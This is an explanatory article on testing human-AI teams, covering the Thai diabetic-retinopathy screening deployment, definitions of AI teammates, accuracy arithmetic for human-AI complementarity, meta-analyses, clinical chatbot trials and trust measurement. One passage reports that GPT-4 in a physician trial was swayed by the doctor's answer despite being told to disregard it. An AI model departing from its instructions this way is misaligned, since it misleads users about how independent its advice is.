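# Testing Human-AI Teams in Medicine, Defence and Transport: Trust, Communication and Shared Decisions

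## Human-AI teams and how they are tested

A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems that pursue the same goal, affect the same situation and coordinate their actions. Clinicians, soldiers, drivers and air traffic controllers now work in such teams, or in something close to them, and the authorities that approve these systems need evidence that the people and the AI work well together. An AI that is accurate by itself can still fail to help its users. Google had this problem when it introduced an eye-screening AI in clinics in Thailand.

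The AI looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, half of whom practise in Bangkok. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) tested the system on 25,326 photographs from the national screening programme. The AI flagged 97% of the images that needed a referral, while the programme's own graders flagged 74%. The graders were ophthalmologists in some regions and nurses or technicians in others. The AI raised slightly more false alarms than they did.

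Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses who used the same technology in eleven Thai clinics. The system analysed only photographs that met a set quality standard. Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images, as MIT Technology Review reported in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). A patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse believed the eye was healthy. The photographs also had to be uploaded to a remote server, and one clinic with a slow connection screened only ten patients in its first two hours. Some nurses worried about the time and travel an on-the-spot referral would require and discouraged patients from taking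 part in the study, according to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*.

The system saved time in the clinics when it worked, so a committee of the US National Academies went too far when it wrote in *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) that the system had proved unusable there. Beede described one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, as "unstoppable" with it. During the study, the researchers also had eye specialists begin reviewing rejected images alongside the patient's records, so that a rejection no longer meant an automatic referral, as Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites and measured 94.7% accuracy for the AI in live use, against 93.5% for the specialists who checked every image.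 By March 2026 the model had provided more than a million screenings in several countries, according to Hassidim and Chou (2026) in *Google Research at The Check Up*. The early problems came from how the AI fitted into the clinics' work, which accuracy tests on stored photographs could not have revealed.

### Testing the AI by itself and testing it at work

Test and evaluation is the planned collection and judgement of evidence on whether a system is fit for use. The easiest evidence to collect is standalone accuracy, meaning how often the AI is right on test cases when no person is involved. Evaluators gather cases that the AI has not seen, ask experts to settle the right answer for each one, run the AI and count. In screening they usually report two fractions:

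- Sensitivity = diseased cases that the AI flags ÷ all diseased cases
- Specificity = healthy cases that the AI clears ÷ all healthy cases

Test results depend on choices that evaluators make before they calculate anything. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues started with 29,943 images and dropped 4,595 that the algorithm, the regional grader or both had judged impossible to grade. They acknowledged that this may have inflated the algorithm's performance. Their expert panel also concentrated on images where the algorithm and the grader disagreed. When the researchers estimated the result of a full expert review, the AI's sensitivity was lower than first measured, but at 86% it was still above the graders' 61%.

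The photographs the system rejects are the bigger problem. Suppose it rejects 20 of 100 images that show disease, roughly its rejection rate in the clinics. At 97% sensitivity, it detects disease in about 78 of the remaining 80. Whether anyone finds the disease in the other 20 depends on the nurse's judgement, the clinic's referral rule and whether the patient can get a day off work. Chatbots also perform worse in use than in tests. Science News reported in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that they identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the lab, but volunteers who consulted them got worse results than with a Google search.

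Defence agencies divide testing into two broad kinds. Engineers use developmental testing to compare a system or its components with their specifications while the design can still change. In operational testing, typical users work with the system, in actual or simulated use, under realistic conditions. According to *Realistic Operational Conditions*, from the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), these conditions include ordinary operators and maintainers, a credible threat and an end-to-end mission. Since December 2024, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) has covered AI-enabled systems specifically. The 2019 accuracy study resembles a developmental test, and the clinic fieldwork resembles an operational one.

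Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, observe that defence evaluators have concentrated on the performance and reliability of the technology and neglected its integration with operators.

Human-systems integration addresses this neglect. Its practitioners design and test a system together with the people, training and procedures it depends on, from first concept to daily operation. They start with the context of use, which covers who the users are, how people and machines divide the work, which situations can arise and what the surroundings are like. They learn this mostly by watching and interviewing people at work. In Thailand, they would have checked the light in the screening rooms and the speed of the internet before anyone fixed the quality threshold. The National Academies committee found that developers had seldom applied these methods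 to human-AI teams, largely because AI came out of research groups and consumer industries that did not customarily use them.

### When a machine counts as a teammate

Everyone who works with a computer coordinates with it in some loose sense, so evaluators need a narrower definition of a team. Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit organisation that runs federally funded research centres, proposed one in a briefing for the Pentagon's testing office, *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021). They count a machine as a teammate only if it pursues the same goal as the people, affects the current state of the problem and coordinates its actions with theirs. A tool handles inputs but has no goals, acts only on direct instruction and completes only the functions assigned to it.

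Their example is a search-and-rescue team in a collapsed building. An autonomous drone looks for survivors from above and alerts a ground robot when it finds one. The robot pulls the person from the rubble and carries them to a human medic. All three work towards the same rescue, change the situation, and depend on what the others have just done. If a person and a machine searched separate sections without any exchange between them, they would share a goal and both affect the outcome, but they would not be a team.

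Besides testing the drone's image recognition, the robot's grip and the medic's skill, an evaluator needs to test how they work together in the rescue. This includes how the drone decides where to search, whether the robot responds properly to the drone's alerts, and whether the three of them reach the most seriously injured first. Wojton and colleagues point to several features of machines that make these things hard to test. People may be unable to see the machine's internal picture of the situation. The machine may also control who receives which information, give itself a task, or in effect give one to a person, as the robot does when it sets a survivor down in front of the medic.

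The Thai eye-screening AI was a tool by this definition. It received a photograph, returned a result and had no part in planning the clinic's day. But when it rejected a photograph, nurses had more work and patients had to travel across the province. A machine can therefore create tasks for people without meeting the conditions for a teammate.

### Capability, interaction and performance

Wojton and colleagues sort what an evaluator can measure into three categories and apply each to the team, the human and the machine. Capability is what the team brings to the test, interaction is how its members work together during it, and performance is the result. The table lists some of their measures.

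| Category | Team | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Information flow, clear roles, compatible knowledge of the mission | Training, experience, physical fitness | Algorithms, sensors, programmed mission knowledge |
| Interaction | Shared awareness of the situation, trust, transfer of workload | Attention, trust, fatigue | Awareness of the situation, monitoring of threats, use of processing power |
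| Performance | Quality of joint decisions, task success, timeliness | Errors, reliance, timeliness | Errors, reliance, timeliness |

The middle row links the others, but according to the paper, evaluators had not been analysing it. For instance, a drone that uses much of its power to search for new survivors may be unavailable when a teammate needs it for something else. An evaluator who looked only at the drone's sensor specifications and the number of people rescued would not know that this had happened.

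They therefore argue against judging a team by mission outcomes alone. A person or machine can perform poorly without damaging the result if another team member makes up for it. Suppose that the drone, the robot and the medic bring out all ten survivors in a test. The drone may have reported people in the order it found them, while the medic noticed that the worst injured were arriving late and kept redirecting the robot. The medic has time to do that with ten survivors, but the same team might fail with forty. The outcome of the first test would show only a success, whereas measures of interaction would have picked up the medic's repeated corrections.

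The logic is sound, but Wojton and colleagues had little evidence for it. They took their interaction measures from earlier research. They wrote that human-machine teams had never undergone test and evaluation, so they could not cite a trial in which the measures had predicted a later failure. A year later, the National Academies committee found that models of human-AI teams described the relevant factors without quantifying their relative importance. The framework therefore gives an evaluator with a limited budget a good checklist but little help in deciding which items to drop.

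### Pairs and multi-person teams

The number of people in a test also limits what the test can show. A test may involve a pair, which is one person working with one AI system, or a multi-person team, in which two or more people coordinate while using an AI system. The Thai clinics had both, if "team" is used loosely enough to include work with a tool.

At the camera, one nurse worked with the AI. The nurse took the photograph, received the AI's result and acted on it. An evaluator can study this pairing by observing one nurse at a time and recording how often the nurse accepts a wrong result, or how many minutes the nurse spends retaking a rejected image.

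The screening service as a whole was a team of several people. Before the AI arrived, nurses emailed batches of normal-looking images to a usually off-site ophthalmologist, who typically answered within one to two weeks. They sent worrying images by instant message, hoping for a quicker reply. Beede and colleagues found that most nurses felt able to tell when an eye was abnormal but could not grade the severity. Several said that doctors undervalued or dismissed their readings, and one of them said, "They don't believe us." These nurses hoped to use the AI's results to show that their readings were correct.

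If that hope came true, the AI would change how much weight a doctor gives to a nurse's opinion. A study that tested each nurse alone with the AI could not detect this, however many nurses took part, because the effect occurs between two people. The AI could also have the opposite effect, with doctors attending to its grade and even less to the nurse. Results from one person working with an AI are a weak guide to such effects. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 experimental papers into five types of team, and they question whether findings transfer from one type to another.

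### The dispute over the word "teammate"

Some researchers prefer not to call AI a teammate. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued in 2021 that designers may be unable to build the perfect teammate the term suggests, and that users will be misled and disappointed. He prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make clear that the machine serves people's goals and that people stay in control. Another argument against the term is that people, not machines, remain legally and morally accountable for what happens.

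This position is stronger because the alternative is vague. Hughes and Habli ask what it would mean to share a goal with an AI, and find that current definitions give researchers no usable way to tell a teammate from a tool. In *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) place interaction, collaboration and teaming on a scale of low, medium and high collaboration. This scale has no obvious point at which a tool becomes a teammate.

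The National Academies committee granted that Shneiderman's arguments had merit but held that an AI can be a teammate. It reasoned that members of a team depend on one another and each act with some autonomy, whereas a helmet or a map doesn't adjust to the soldier, however heavily the soldier depends on it. A teammate in this sense need not be human. Armed forces have long worked with animals, and the response to the 2021 collapse of the Surfside apartment building in Florida combined people, search dogs and uncrewed aircraft. The committee also rejected the idea that calling an AI a teammate makes it a person's equal in authority or responsibility, and noted general agreement that a human should be in charge. In its view, the practical benefit of treating AI as a teammate is that designers can draw on decades of research on human teams, including how teammates back each other up and adapt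 when conditions change.

The example of search dogs answers the objection that a teammate has to be human. It does less to answer Shneiderman's worry about false expectations, because nobody expects a search dog to explain its plan. In 2022, the committee conceded that AI systems fell substantially short of what an effective teammate needs, but the systems have advanced since then. Google is now testing AMIE, a research system made of several AI agents, for taking a patient's history before a visit and flagging urgent symptoms. Hassidim and Chou say such agents turn AI from a tool into a "true collaborator". They are Google executives describing Google's work, but a system that questions the patient and decides what to flag does come closer to meeting the three conditions than one that grades a photograph.

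Whether a machine is called a tool or a teammate affects what an evaluator measures. Someone testing a tool checks whether it performs its function and how well a person does the job with it, which Wojton and colleagues think existing methods handle well. Someone testing a teammate must also score how well the machine cooperates: whether it alerts the right partner in time, takes over work from an overloaded partner and changes its role when the plan changes. Those scores can only come from testing the people and the machine together.

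The National Academies committee proposed two measures for human-AI teams. The first is the time an AI needs to resolve its uncertainty about the situation, its role or the plan, divided by the time available for the decision. If a drone takes 45 seconds to determine which survivor is most badly hurt and a robot must move within 60 seconds, the ratio is 0.75. The committee wanted this ratio to be far below 1. The second is the over-promise rate, the share of relevant task situations in which the AI does less than its users expected.

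The eye-screening AI in Thailand is a reason not to let the label "tool" or "teammate" decide how much testing a system gets. It was a tool, yet it caused the kinds of problems that interaction measures are meant to detect. It makes more sense to choose measures by how the system affects other people's work. The label still needs care because it may affect the over-promise rate, which falls when the AI improves but also when people expect less of it. Participants told to expect a new teammate may well expect more than those told to expect a new instrument, and the same machine would then score worse.

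## Comparing the team with the AI alone and the people alone

To find out whether people and an AI are worth combining, an evaluator needs to score the people alone, the AI alone and the team on the same cases. Many studies don't test the AI alone, so they can show that the AI helps its users but can't show that the team performs better than the AI would by itself.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of success. A team achieves human augmentation if it does better than its people alone. It achieves complementarity, which the paper calls synergy, if it does better than both the people alone and the AI alone. Suppose a radiologist reads 80% of scans correctly alone and 85% with an AI's help, while the AI alone reads 90% correctly. The AI has improved the radiologist's work, but the hospital would get more correct readings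 from the AI alone. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* notes that some healthcare researchers use the terms weak and strong complementarity instead.

Augmentation is a sensible goal when law, ethics or safety prevents an AI from working alone. Otherwise, the team has to outperform both the AI alone and the people alone, because an organisation could use whichever of those is better.

The three scores also have to cover the same work, including cases the AI declines to judge, such as the photographs the Thai eye-screening AI rejected. People working alone should have the search engines, reference books and colleagues they normally use. Otherwise, the measured benefit of the AI includes help that a textbook would have provided.

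### How the team's accuracy is made up

When an AI gives advice and a person makes the final decision, the advice in each case is either right or wrong. The team's correct answers are the right advice that the person keeps plus the wrong advice that the person corrects. In probabilities:

Team accuracy = P(AI right) × P(final answer right, given AI right) + P(AI wrong) × P(final answer right, given AI wrong)

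Take an AI that is right 90% of the time and a person who keeps right advice in 95% of cases and corrects wrong advice in 20%:

Team accuracy = 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.855 + 0.020 = 87.5%

This team does worse than the AI alone. In 1,000 cases, the AI gives 900 right answers, and the person overturns 45 of them. The AI also makes 100 errors, and the person corrects 20. The team therefore gets 25 fewer answers right than the AI. To match the AI, the person would have to correct 45 of the 100 errors instead of 20.

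A team beats the AI alone only if the person corrects more errors than they introduce. This becomes harder as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to overturn. The table gives the share of the AI's errors that a person must correct to match the AI alone.

| AI's accuracy alone | Person keeps 95% of right advice | Person keeps 99% of right advice |
|---|---|---|
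| 80% | 20% | 4% |
| 90% | 45% | 9% |
| 95% | 95% | 19% |
| 99% | Impossible | 99% |

If the AI is more than about 95% accurate, a reviewer who overturns one in twenty of its right answers makes the team less accurate than the AI alone, even if the reviewer corrects every mistake.

Greater trust in the AI cannot produce complementarity by itself. Hofmann (2026), in *AI-supported clinical decision-making*, simulated 27 artificial physicians with different levels of competence, certainty and trust. Trust was the chance that a physician would adopt the AI's answer when the two disagreed. If that chance is the same whether the AI is right or wrong, the team's accuracy reduces to:

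Team accuracy = person's accuracy + trust × (AI's accuracy − person's accuracy)

Following the AI can change the result only when the person and the AI disagree. It gains the cases where only the AI is right and loses those where only the person is right, so the net gain from always following the AI equals its accuracy minus the person's. Suppose the person is right 80% of the time and the AI 90%. If the person follows the AI in half of their disagreements, regardless of which one is right, the team reaches 85%. If the person always follows the AI, the team reaches 90%. To do better than that, the person has to follow the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

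Hofmann gave the artificial physicians a confidence signal that tended to be high when the AI was right and low when it was wrong. When the AI was right 60% of the time, the signal raised the median improvement over working without the AI from 15.5% to 38.4%. Without the signal, some physicians who were highly competent and certain did worse when they trusted a weak AI too much. Real AI systems may express their confidence less reliably than Hofmann assumed.

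Evaluators can estimate both conditional rates by recording the AI's advice and the final answer in each case. If they also record the person's answer before seeing the advice, they can refine these rates into ratios of appropriate reliance. The formula is limited because it treats all errors as equally serious and requires the AI's accuracy in the actual exchange with the user, which may be well below its accuracy in a test.

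### What the experiments show on average

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the results of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that scored the team, the AI alone and the people alone. The experiments came from 74 papers, selected from an initial 5,126. Some experiments measured accuracy and others error or quality, so the researchers converted the results into a common unit, Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

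Across 370 such comparisons, the teams scored on average 0.64 higher than the people alone, but 0.23 lower than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The 95% confidence interval for the shortfall ran from 0.07 to 0.39.

The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. The teams beat both by 0.46 when the people outperformed the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when it outperformed the people. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, the people 55% and the team 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI scored 73%, the people 81% and the team 90%.

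The formula gives the minimum number of AI answers that the participants must have changed. The AI classified 73 out of 100 bird pictures correctly. To reach 90, the participants must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 errors, even if they kept all of its correct answers. With the hotel reviews, they must have overturned at least four correct answers. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to rely on an AI, which fits these figures.

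In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. About 85% of the effect sizes came from tasks in which participants chose from a fixed set of options. Teams did worse on those tasks (an effect size of −0.27) and better on tasks such as writing or making images (0.19), although the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence, which researchers had studied extensively, made no significant difference.

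Few of those experiments used generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the comparison with experiments that did, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. Teams scored 0.53 above the people alone and 0.35 below the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. The shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the confidence intervals overlap and the selection rules differed, so the results don't establish a trend.

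Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the new analysis could be used to compare teams with the better of the people alone and the AI alone, because the others had not tested the AI alone. When the researchers removed outliers among the 54, the teams' shortfall fell to 0.20. Teams did better when the people and the AI divided the work, though the analysis can't show that the division caused the improvement. Using AI agents in the analysis adds some risk of error. A checking agent built on another company's model agreed with 83% of the decisions on which papers to include and found no wrong numbers in 30 papers. The disagreements involved papers whose full text the checking agent could not open.

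Healthcare studies show a similar pattern. Qian (2026), in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, describes a review by Liu and colleagues that pooled 52 studies of human-AI teams in healthcare. AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but teams outperformed both the clinicians alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. Qian doesn't give the size of these effects, so they can't be compared with Vaccaro and colleagues' figures.

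Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians using language models did not consistently outperform the models alone in studies that compared the two. Even the benefit over clinicians working alone was uncertain. As Duke AI Health points out in its *AI Health Roundup* (2026), the range of effects expected in a new clinical setting included no benefit. A hospital therefore can't assume that it will see the average gain reported in published experiments.

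### Two trials with language models

The chatbot result that Science News reported, with high accuracy in the lab but poor results for users, came from a randomised trial in Britain. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults written scenarios about someone falling ill at home. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

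The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. They collected 600 responses in each group between August and October 2024. The three models are more than two years old, and OpenAI is now on GPT-6, which is used for part of the reading in *AutoAnalysis*.

Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They were no better at choosing an action than the control group, who had ordinary resources, and they were worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher. The AI therefore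 did not improve on ordinary resources, and the teams did not achieve complementarity.

Bean and colleagues read the conversations to find out why accuracy fell. The models' replies included a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations they examined closely, the user's first message lacked necessary information, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models' advice was also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model's advice to one was to seek emergency care and to the other was to lie down in a dark room.

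Users then had to choose among the models' suggestions, which averaged 2.21 conditions per conversation. Of these suggestions, 34% were correct, and the conditions users finally listed were correct only slightly more often, at 39%. In about three conversations out of ten, users received no correct suggestion, so an evaluator who put the models' 94.9% into the team-accuracy formula would wrongly infer that users had rejected nearly two-thirds of the right advice.

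Newer models may be better at asking for missing symptoms. Bean and colleagues expected them to score higher on medical tests but were unsure whether users would benefit. The study's scenarios also covered common conditions, and its participants weren't ill or frightened. Evaluators can't replace real people in these tests with another AI playing the patient. When the researchers tried this, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to those of real people.

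A trial with doctors had better results. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, wrote instructions that made GPT-4 work through a diagnosis with a clinician. The AI and the clinician each analysed the case. The AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis. Seventy US physicians worked on up to six written cases in an hour. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, while the other answered using conventional resources before consulting the AI. The trial ran from December 2024 to January 2025, so its model is also old.

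Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% for physicians using only conventional resources. The AI alone scored 87% in the detailed results and 90% in the abstract. Its lead over the teams was not statistically significant, but the AI-alone score came from just 30 responses, too few to show that the teams were as good as the AI.

Everett and colleagues had no separate group of physicians without AI, so the 75% is the average for the initial answers of the group that consulted the AI second. Some of that group's improvement to 82% may have come from looking at the case again. The difference between 75% and 85% is better evidence for the AI, because it is between two randomly assigned groups.

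Consulting the AI after making their own diagnoses raised physicians' scores on the final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases but lowered them in 8%. The physician's answer also influenced the AI, even though the researchers had told it to disregard that answer. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them first, and 3% when it had not. This AI's second opinion was therefore less independent than it looked, and its accuracy when working alone may differ from its accuracy after reading the physician's answer.

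An earlier trial by some of the same researchers used identical cases and an unmodified chatbot, and found no significant benefit for physicians. Everett and colleagues credit the improvement to their design, which probably helped. But 32% of the earlier participants had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new trial, so experience may explain part of the difference. The new trial and the one by Bean and colleagues both tested pairs, not multi-person teams.

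### Changing only how the person takes part

Singh and Szajnfarber used a simulation to study the effect of changing the person's role while keeping the technology the same. In the simulation, a drone scans the roads ahead of an uncrewed ground vehicle that has to cross a minefield. A person or an AI judges whether each road is clear and chooses the route.

Singh and Szajnfarber's *Understanding the Tradeoffs of Human-AI System Architecting* gives figures for a simple case in which a vehicle travels along a road that may be mined. The AI needs one minute to analyse a stretch of road and a human expert needs 30, but the AI's accuracy varies more with the terrain. Hitting a mine delays the vehicle by 40 minutes. When the two are combined, a person takes five minutes to check how confident the AI is and sends a stretch to the expert if the AI's judgement is no better than chance.

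The AI alone crossed in 75.6 minutes on average and hit 0.26 mines per run. The human-AI team took 101.8 minutes and hit none. Humans alone also hit none but took 212 minutes, or 137 according to another slide in the same presentation.

The combination was safer than the AI alone and faster than the humans alone, but slower than the AI. Adding the human to the AI lengthened each run by 26 minutes and avoided 0.26 mines per run, or about 100 minutes for each mine avoided. A commander who would accept that delay to avoid a mine should prefer the combination. Evaluators who measure both speed and safety need to agree on how much delay is acceptable for a given gain in safety before they can call a team complementary.

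In 2025, Singh and Szajnfarber compared a larger set of arrangements. In one, the AI could overrule a human's reading of a road if it was clearly more confident. In another, a human could veto the AI's route but didn't have to act. Changing only the arrangement significantly altered the results, and some combinations performed outside the range between humans alone and AI alone. Enlarging the map also changed how the arrangements compared, even when the density of mines stayed the same.

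The humans in this simulation were sets of rules, whereas the US Air Force has run its planning experiments with real personnel. One simulated human demanded less confidence from the AI after each correct judgement and 20% more after an encounter with a mine. Real soldiers might react more strongly, or not notice. The statistical significance adds little, since adding more runs to a simulation can make even a small difference significant. The results show that a person's role can matter a great deal, but not which role would suit an actual unit. Singh's dissertation, *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives*, reasonably recommends using such simulations to choose which arrangements to test with people.

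### The argument for removing the person

If the AI alone does better than the team, it seems to follow that the person should be removed. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay published in the medical journal JAMA on 14 August 2026, argues this for the cognitive parts of medicine. It claims that generative AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing by the guidelines and managing chronic disease. It predicts that the gap will grow because AI keeps improving while physicians who use it lose skills. It concludes that once the AI is consistently better, a physician who checks the AI's work is likely to make it worse.

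The arithmetic supports that conclusion when the AI is very accurate, and so does the loss of 0.54 that Vaccaro and colleagues found where the AI was the stronger partner. The essay also draws on research on people's reluctance to take advice from algorithms. This reluctance appears in 75% of studies of such advice and is strongest among experts, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service.

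Other evidence in the essay is less relevant, including two examples that Physicians Practice (2026) describes. An AI at the Cedars-Sinai hospital gave optimal treatment recommendations in 77.1% of 461 real cases, compared with 67.1% for physicians. In 56 complex cases, a Microsoft system made the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians working without their usual access to colleagues, textbooks and the internet. Both comparisons set the AI against physicians alone, so neither shows how a physician working with the AI would have done.

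Few trials have directly compared clinician-AI teams with the AI alone. Most of them used old models, and the AI alone did not always do better. As the AI becomes more accurate, a reviewer has to catch a larger share of its errors for the team to do better than the AI alone, so the case for removing the reviewer has probably become stronger since those trials. Measuring how much stronger would require new trials that compare the team, the AI alone and the clinicians alone.

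Even when the AI alone beats the team, people can still review some of the cases, rather than all or none. At a meeting summarised in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School described a study of 227 radiologists. The AI outperformed 78% of them on one measure of accuracy, but its advice didn't improve their performance on average, because they gave it too little weight. Rajpurkar proposed that the AI read the cases where its confidence is high and clinicians handle the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure.

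Suppose an AI is right in 780 of the 800 cases it is confident about and in 120 of the other 200, so it scores 90% overall. If clinicians get 150 of those 200 right by themselves, giving them those cases raises the total to 930, or 93%. The team achieves complementarity even though no one reviews the AI's confident answers. This works only if the AI can identify its difficult cases and the clinicians are better at them. An evaluator can test both conditions.

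Rare cases are a common reason for keeping a person on the team. A score of 90% on ordinary cases is weak evidence of performance on a disease that appears once in 10,000 patients. Everett and colleagues used six cases and Bean and colleagues ten common conditions, so neither trial could measure performance on rare cases. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (BMJ Digital Health & AI, 2026) notes that studies in which AI outperforms doctors don't reflect the full range of clinical practice. Everett and colleagues cite research on medical images in which people remained better at unusual cases that required context or experience.

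But the person has to recognise that the AI has got the rare case wrong, which experts often struggle to do, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*. The severity of the errors also matters. In the example of 1,000 cases, the person corrected 20 errors and introduced 45, but would still reduce total harm if the corrected errors were on average more than 2.25 times as harmful as the introduced ones. Anyone who wants to keep a reviewer for rare cases should therefore test the team on a set with many such cases and weight the errors by their consequences.

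Accountability is a reason to keep a person on the team even if that person doesn't make it more accurate. The American College of Physicians holds that AI should support doctors' decisions, not replace them. A patient may reasonably want someone who can explain a decision and answer for it. There is little evidence on how well human review provides this. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers often discussed accountability and patient safety but rarely tested them.

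If a person must remain for this reason, the AI-alone score is still useful because it shows how much the requirement reduces accuracy, which is 2.5 percentage points in the worked example. An authority might accept that reduction, or might move the person from approving each answer to auditing samples and investigating complaints. Keeping a doctor to sign off answers that they have neither the time nor the information to check would give patients someone to blame but little protection.

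The strongest reason not to treat one test as final is that conditions change. A person who keeps 95% of right advice and corrects 20% of errors makes the team less accurate than the AI alone when the AI is right more than 80% of the time, and more accurate when it is right less often. If new terrain or a new group of patients cut the AI's accuracy from 90% to 70%, the team with this person would be right 72.5% of the time, more often than the AI alone. In Singh's dissertation, changes in the simulated environment altered the balance of speed and risk for many arrangements, and therefore which one was most suitable.

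The person's rates may also change, because unfamiliar conditions are difficult for people too, and someone who has approved thousands of correct answers may have lost the skill to spot a wrong one. An organisation that removes the reviewer should therefore still have people judge a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's answer. It should also repeat the three-way comparison whenever the model, the users or the cases change.

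## Measuring trust and reliance

Whether a team does better than its AI alone depends on how often people accept the AI's correct advice and correct its wrong advice. To explain why people differ in this, evaluators measure three things that are often confused in everyday speech. Trust is a person's belief that they can depend on the AI when the outcome is uncertain. Trustworthiness is how dependable the AI actually is for a given task under given conditions. Reliance is what the person does with the AI, such as following its advice or leaving a task to it.

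People sometimes rely on advice they don't trust. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a bank customer who distrusts the adviser but decides that following the advice is the best option. A customer who trusts the adviser may still reject a particular recommendation.

Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, use the US Army's Patriot missile-defence system as an example of too much trust. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged, but it also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The operators had time to examine the tracks and stop the engagements but didn't, partly because the Army had trained them to trust the system instead of questioning it. Testers had tried Patriot in a few intercept flights against aircraft, tens of passes by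 live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flights. In the war, friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features the tests had not included. Patriot was much more trustworthy at intercepting ballistic missiles than at recognising friendly aircraft, so operators needed to trust it less when it identified aircraft.

Evaluators aim for calibration, a match between a person's trust or reliance and how well the AI performs in the conditions where it is used. People accept an AI's errors when they trust it too much and waste time redoing its good work when they trust it too little. Razin and Alexander warn that vendors have an interest in maximising trust. A testing office shouldn't count a rise in users' trust as a success unless the system performs well enough to justify it.

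Good calibration doesn't guarantee good results. The National Academies committee notes that calibration makes no difference when the person and the AI tend to succeed and fail on the same cases. Relying on an AI that is worse than the person at a task can also make sense if this frees the person for something more important.

### Questionnaires

Razin and Alexander counted more than 60 proposed measures of trust in AI and autonomous systems. The most widely used questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000. It has 12 statements, including "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive". Respondents rate each from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Evaluators reverse the ratings of the negative statements, so a 2 for "deceptive" counts as a 6, then average all 12 ratings.

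Researchers used the Jian scale for two decades but did little to test it. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a more thorough test. In one study, 270 Americans each read a short story about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical diagnosis app that performed either well or badly. Trust scores were 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher for the systems that performed well, a very large difference. In a second study, the stories varied the system's integrity, meaning whether it acted fairly and in line with the user's goals, and the differences were about as large or larger. The scores also predicted whether people said they would follow the system. In the integrity study, a statistical model explained between 30% and 55% of the variation in these intentions without the trust scores, and more than 70% with them.

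These results show that the scale can detect a clear difference in trustworthiness. But the participants only read about the systems and said what they would do, and none had to accept or reject any advice.

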